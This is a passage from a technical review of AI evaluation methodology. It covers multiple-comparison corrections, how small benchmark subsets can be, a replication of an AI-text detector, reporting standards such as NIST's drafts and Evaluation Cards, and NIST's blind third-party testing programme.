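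The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Both limit the chance of making any false claim. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false claims among the claims made. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, then accepts the claims with the k smallest p-values.

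Suppose a team compares its monitor with a baseline on five datasets and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30.

| Method | Significant results |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3 |
| Holm | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |

Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences, so it is usually the better choice when one false claim would be serious. Benjamini–Hochberg makes more sense for screening many methods before a second test. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory. This is sound if the researchers choose the main tests before seeing the results.

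Correcting for multiple comparisons changed the conclusions about Mandujano Reyes's six models. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without correction and three with either Bonferroni or Holm. Under the full mixed model, only two remained significant, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. Selecting the best of many tuned configurations, as in the sparse autoencoder studies, is also a form of multiple testing, but a correction that counts only the final comparisons does not account for it.

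### How small a benchmark can be

Developers often save money by testing models on a small part of a benchmark. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how large the accuracy gap between two models must be for such a subset to rank them correctly. They used stored results for hundreds of models, selected subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions, and checked whether each subset ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They defined the required gap as the smallest one at which the two orders agree at least 80% of the time.

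With ten random questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap had to be 20 points. Some selection methods do better by using earlier models' results to find informative questions. Anchor Points groups questions on which models behave similarly and picks one from each group, while tinyBenchmarks groups them using a statistical model of question difficulty. The table gives the required gaps on MMLU-Pro, in points, averaged over 100 trials.

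| Selection method | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 | 3.7 |

With ten questions, even the best method could not reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. At around 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the more elaborate methods on the three larger benchmarks, and the gap needed to rank models reliably was 2 points or less.

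Small benchmark subsets are least useful for comparing similar models. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and no 25-question subset could reliably rank those pairs. With 1,000 questions, most methods still could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that differed by 2 points or less.

These gaps are much smaller than the ones Miller's formula would give because Yauney and colleagues set a lower standard. They require a test to rank two models correctly only 80% of the time, and a coin toss would do so half the time. Under a normal approximation, a gap of 0.84 standard errors is enough to meet that standard. Detecting a difference at the 5% level with 80% power takes a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which requires about eleven times as many questions for a gap of the same size. A subset of 100 questions may be enough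 to decide which of several training runs to continue, but a published claim that one model outperforms another needs a larger test.

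## Replication and reporting standards

A significance test shows how far chance could explain a result, assuming that the software did what the paper describes. Another team can check this only by repeating the work. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) replicated a detector of AI-written text and ran into many of the problems that reporting standards try to prevent.

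### Repeating a text detector

The detector came from AuTexTification 2023, a competition in which every team worked on the same English and Spanish texts. The two tasks were to separate human from machine writing and to identify which of six models had written a text. Przybyla and colleagues entered Hybrid, which combined a fine-tuned language model with a component that measured how predictable each token was, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Hybrid+ also used word frequencies and grammatical correctness.

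Skurla and colleagues had the paper, the official data and a public code repository. They ran the released code after small repairs, and also wrote their own version from the paper's description, using the code to check details. The table gives macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

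| Task | System | Published | Released code | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine, English | Hybrid | 0.740 | 0.603 | 0.810 |
| Human or machine, English | Hybrid+ | 0.810 | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Human or machine, Spanish | Hybrid | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.717 |
| Human or machine, Spanish | Hybrid+ | 0.710 | 0.655 | 0.743 |
| Which model, English | Hybrid | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
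| Which model, English | Hybrid+ | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| Which model, Spanish | Hybrid | 0.620 | 0.534 | 0.592 |
| Which model, Spanish | Hybrid+ | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.567 |

The re-implementation's scores differ from the published scores by 0.008 to 0.070. The released code scores lower than published in every row, by 0.018 to 0.137, and its average gap is about twice the re-implementation's. The repository may not contain the version that Przybyla and colleagues used in the competition.

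The top-scoring method also changes in replication. In the published scores, Hybrid+ leads on the first task and Hybrid on the second, in both languages. The released code reproduces those winners only in English, and the re-implementation reproduces them only in Spanish. Several of these leads are below 0.01, so the published ranking was already weak.

Skurla and colleagues found several likely causes:

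- **Validation data.** The paper describes a random 20% of the training texts, but the code uses a fixed split by topic.
- **Stopping rule.** According to the paper, training stops at the first round that scores within 0.01 of the best. The code trains for 20 rounds and has no rule for choosing one.
- **Missing models.** By November 2025, two Spanish language models that the system needed were no longer available, so the researchers used substitutes.
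- **Unstated details.** The grammar features compare words within five positions of each other, which the paper does not mention. For another group of features, used in a separate classifier, there was neither code nor a full list.
- **Library versions.** Versions 4 and 5 of the Transformers library gave slightly different outputs.

Chance explains some of the gaps. Over three seeds, the re-implemented Hybrid+ had a standard deviation of 0.077 on the first English task, so its gap of 0.014 from the published score is well within the variation between runs. On the second Spanish task, Hybrid averaged 0.589, well below the published 0.620, with a standard deviation of only 0.003. The substitute models may explain that gap, but Hybrid+ also missed its published score on the second English task by several standard deviations (0.588 against 0.570), even though no English model was missing. Three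 runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and too many things changed at once to tell from the table how much each one mattered.

The replication also found that the predictability component alone was a strong baseline for detecting machine-written text. It scored 0.887 on the first English task and 0.764 on the first Spanish one, higher than either hybrid, and Skurla and colleagues list no published score for it. The hybrids' added complexity appears to have made detection worse, although the component alone was much worse at identifying which model wrote a text.

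Skurla and colleagues then built an improved system with newer multilingual models. On the second Spanish task, its version of Hybrid averaged 0.639, which is 0.050 above their re-implementation, 0.019 above the published score and 0.105 above the released code's score. They used their re-implementation as the baseline, which is the fairest choice because both systems ran with the same seeds and software. A team that wanted to report a larger gain could have used the released code as its baseline and truthfully said that it was the original authors' program.

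### Three levels of replication

People use "replication" for at least three activities, which test different claims.

| Activity | What success shows | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the code | The published score follows from the released files | Pinned versions of models and libraries, data splits, prompts, seeds |
| Re-implementing the method | The result does not depend on a bug or an unstated choice | A full description, including stopping and selection rules, and raw outputs to compare |
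| Testing on new data | The result holds beyond the original test | A frozen method with its thresholds, new labelled data, a record of failed runs |

Releasing code does not guarantee that others can reproduce a paper's results. Skurla and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Arvan and colleagues, who reproduced only 25% of a set of language-processing papers with open code.

Re-running a method's code exactly also doesn't show how well the method works on other kinds of text. In AuTexTification, the training texts were legal documents, tweets and Wikipedia articles, while the test texts were news and reviews. The improved Hybrid scored 0.959 at separating human from machine writing on English validation texts from the training genres, but averaged 0.828 on the test texts.

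Publishing raw outputs lets other researchers correct a scoring error without rerunning the models. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that was confident and right could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the Princeton researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

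Failed runs matter too, because they reveal the tuning budget.

### When the model changes or disappears

Researchers could once download the missing Spanish models. Models that companies host are even harder to retest in the same version, because a company can update or retire them without notice. The same model can also vary between hosts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve it with compressed weights or a shorter context, and that software bugs can degrade it in ways that are hard to see in an average score.

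The network advises evaluators to record the model version and provider, and to check that results on an exploratory set of two to five items roughly match the developer's published scores. With five items and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 18 percentage points, so this check would detect a model that returns nonsense but not a five-point drop in accuracy.

Updates to a hosted model are another reason to rerun both methods instead of copying a rival's earlier score, since an update could explain the whole difference between the scores. If the model is no longer available, researchers can still apply a new judge or text-reading monitor to saved replies, but they can train a new probe only if someone also saved the activations, which companies rarely give to outside users.

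### The standards compared

Several organisations have tried to set out what evaluators should do and report. NIST released its draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. There was no sign of a final version by early October. The network's document builds on the draft and is for third-party evaluators.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents software that gathers results already published by developers, leaderboards and independent testers, puts them in a common format and marks what is missing. The table compares the three approaches, with the NIST column based on the Princeton researchers' comment.

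| Item | NIST draft | Network | Evaluation Cards | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Define the objective | Define the construct and its limits | Has fields for goals and construct | One score |
| Prompts and settings | Document them | Document and justify them | Flags a missing temperature or output limit | Both |
| Equal conditions | A design principle | Same scoring always, same prompts if the purpose requires it | Flags differences in set-up | Comparison |
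| Uncertainty | Quantify it | Report errors or intervals | Ignores it when flagging divergent scores | Both |
| Raw outputs | Release transcripts, as an emerging practice | Keep full logs | Accepts item-level records | Both |
| Conclusions | Qualify claims | Outside its scope | Shows caveats but gives no grade | One score |

Most of these items help readers understand one model's score. They are necessary for a comparison but not enough, because two fully documented scores can come from different tests. A disclosure card such as the one proposed with *SafetyRepro*, which records the template, decoding and scoring rule, makes a comparison possible only if both models have a card and someone checks that the entries match.

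Two of the network's other recommendations are more directly useful for comparing methods. Evaluators should record the settings they tried and discarded, and use separate items for tuning and for the final score. But a paper could follow both rules and still present an unfair comparison, for example if it reported trying fifty configurations of its own monitor and one of the baseline.

*Evaluation Cards* adds a label showing whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. It also flags scores for the same model that differ by more than 5%, whatever the size of the benchmark. This rule is crude because scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier. A six-point gap can be noise on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, but even two points could be a real difference on a test with 10,000. NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, offers better ways to judge such gaps.

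According to the network's document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets three requirements for tests of a model: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test was supposed to measure rather than a fault in the set-up, and external validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. A developer could meet all three requirements for its own model without comparing it with anything else.

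A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, may leave organisations with fewer scores in common. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This suits a hospital choosing a system for its own patients, but the hospital's results would be hard to compare with those of other organisations.

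### How much evaluators report

Reuel and colleagues applied their software to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (their main text gives 101,955). They found large gaps:

- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings the researchers considered essential for re-running the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.
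- For agent benchmarks, the plan and limits of the evaluation were missing in every case.
- On 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark.

In 94 of the 181 groups (52%) where different organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

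The median benchmark had 3 of its 28 documentation fields filled (10.7%). This figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented. The software could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to an automatically generated description, so most had none, even if their papers explain them well. One of the 28 fields, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, exists only in *Evaluation Cards*, so nobody could have filled it in beforehand.

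The count of missing settings may also be too high. Some results come from leaderboards, which may omit a temperature that the accompanying paper gives, and temperature is irrelevant when a harness scores log-probabilities without generating text. On the other hand, the list of essential settings leaves out seeds and hardware, so some of the 3.5% that pass may still be impossible to reproduce. The exact percentages are uncertain, but they are so high that the general finding is probably right. Readers who rely on public tables usually cannot tell whether two scores come from the same test.

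Most evaluation software lacks features that would make good reporting easier. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* examined 57 evaluation harnesses. Nearly all could compute an average score, but only 13 could estimate its uncertainty. Twelve offered a container image, which packages the whole software environment and makes an evaluation much easier to re-run. Five could warn users when a score dropped between runs.

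The study also classified 16,560 problems that users had reported. Missing features (24%), poor documentation (20%) and missing checks on inputs or outputs (17%) were the most common causes. Only 8% involved code that ran but produced wrong results. That share is probably an underestimate, because a faulty scoring rule, which may shift a score by only a few points, is harder to notice than a crash.

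### Cost, secrecy, box-ticking and scope

Careful evaluation costs money, and small teams may not be able to follow every recommendation. The network accepts this and leaves open which items they should put first. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a suggestion from France's evaluation institute that evaluators begin with the decision their results will inform, run light tests first, and state the limitations. Much of the record is cheap to keep because a harness can save the code version, settings and outputs automatically, whereas repeated runs and human labels are expensive. A team short of money could save everything and spend its budget on repeating the one or two comparisons that its conclusion depends on.

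The need to keep some test items secret is a more serious difficulty. Publishing items lets developers train on them, and items about biological weapons or cyberattacks could help attackers. AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for sensitive datasets and jailbreak methods. Evaluators can usually publish their settings, scoring rules and item-level results without the items themselves. But outsiders could not then run a blind baseline and could miss a flaw like the date shortcut in WikiMIA, so someone independent needs access to the private items.

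The strongest objection to reporting checklists is that researchers can complete them without making a sound comparison. The AuTexTification system had a public repository, so it would have passed any check for available code, but running that code gave a score 0.137 below the published one. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score cannot measure rigour, and they argue that forms place a heavy burden on evaluators, who have not widely adopted them. Automatic records reduce this burden, but someone still has to run the code or examine the baseline to find out whether the comparison is sound.

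The network's document also has a narrow scope. Besides agents, it excludes red-teaming and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many disputes over safety methods arise in those areas. The network's members plan to work on agents next, and NIST's draft covers agent systems. Because the network's document is about scoring models, a team comparing a probe with a language-model monitor would have to add its own rules for training data, thresholds and false alarms.

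### Whether checklists improve results

The evidence for these problems is much stronger than the evidence that standards solve them. NIST bases its draft on its experience evaluating models and on measurement research, and the network bases its document on its members' work. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, whose feedback on *Evaluation Cards* was generally positive. One said it saved a lot of time. None of this shows that a checklist makes results more accurate or easier to replicate.

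A convincing study would randomly assign papers to use a checklist or follow ordinary practice, then have independent teams try to reproduce them. If the success rate without a checklist were 25%, as in Arvan and colleagues' study, and the checklist raised it to 40%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 150 papers in each group. Replicating every paper would be expensive. A cheaper study could give an automatic record of their settings to a randomly chosen group of authors, and measure whether the code released by each group reproduces the main score.

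### Blind testing by a third party

An independent organisation can run the tests instead of asking developers to report better. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on July 24. Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same metrics. It plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

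This prevents several distortions in self-reported scores. A developer cannot try different scoring rules and report the most flattering result, or copy a rival's score from older software. It also cannot train on the test items, provided NIST keeps them secret. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material.

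NIST's programme is still very small. It opened with results from a single model, so it has not yet compared anything. Its first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in video. NIST intends to expand to hundreds of tasks over four phases but gives no dates for most of the phases. It also warns that scores on the current tasks may not predict performance on new ones.

Blind testing does not equalise how much developers tune their methods before submission, so a developer may still win partly by trying more versions privately. A developer can also submit twenty versions and advertise the best score, which uses the hidden test as validation data, so the organiser needs to limit entries or publish every result.

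Hidden data can also have flaws that readers can't see. NIST could reduce this risk by running blind baselines on each dataset and publishing their scores beside the models' scores, so that readers could spot a shortcut without seeing the items.

To compare probes with language-model monitors, the organiser of a similar service for safety monitors would have to run the monitored model on hidden conversations and supply its activations to the probes in the same closed environment. Each team could then submit a monitor with its threshold already fixed, and the organiser could measure its detection rate, false alarms and cost on conversations no team had seen.
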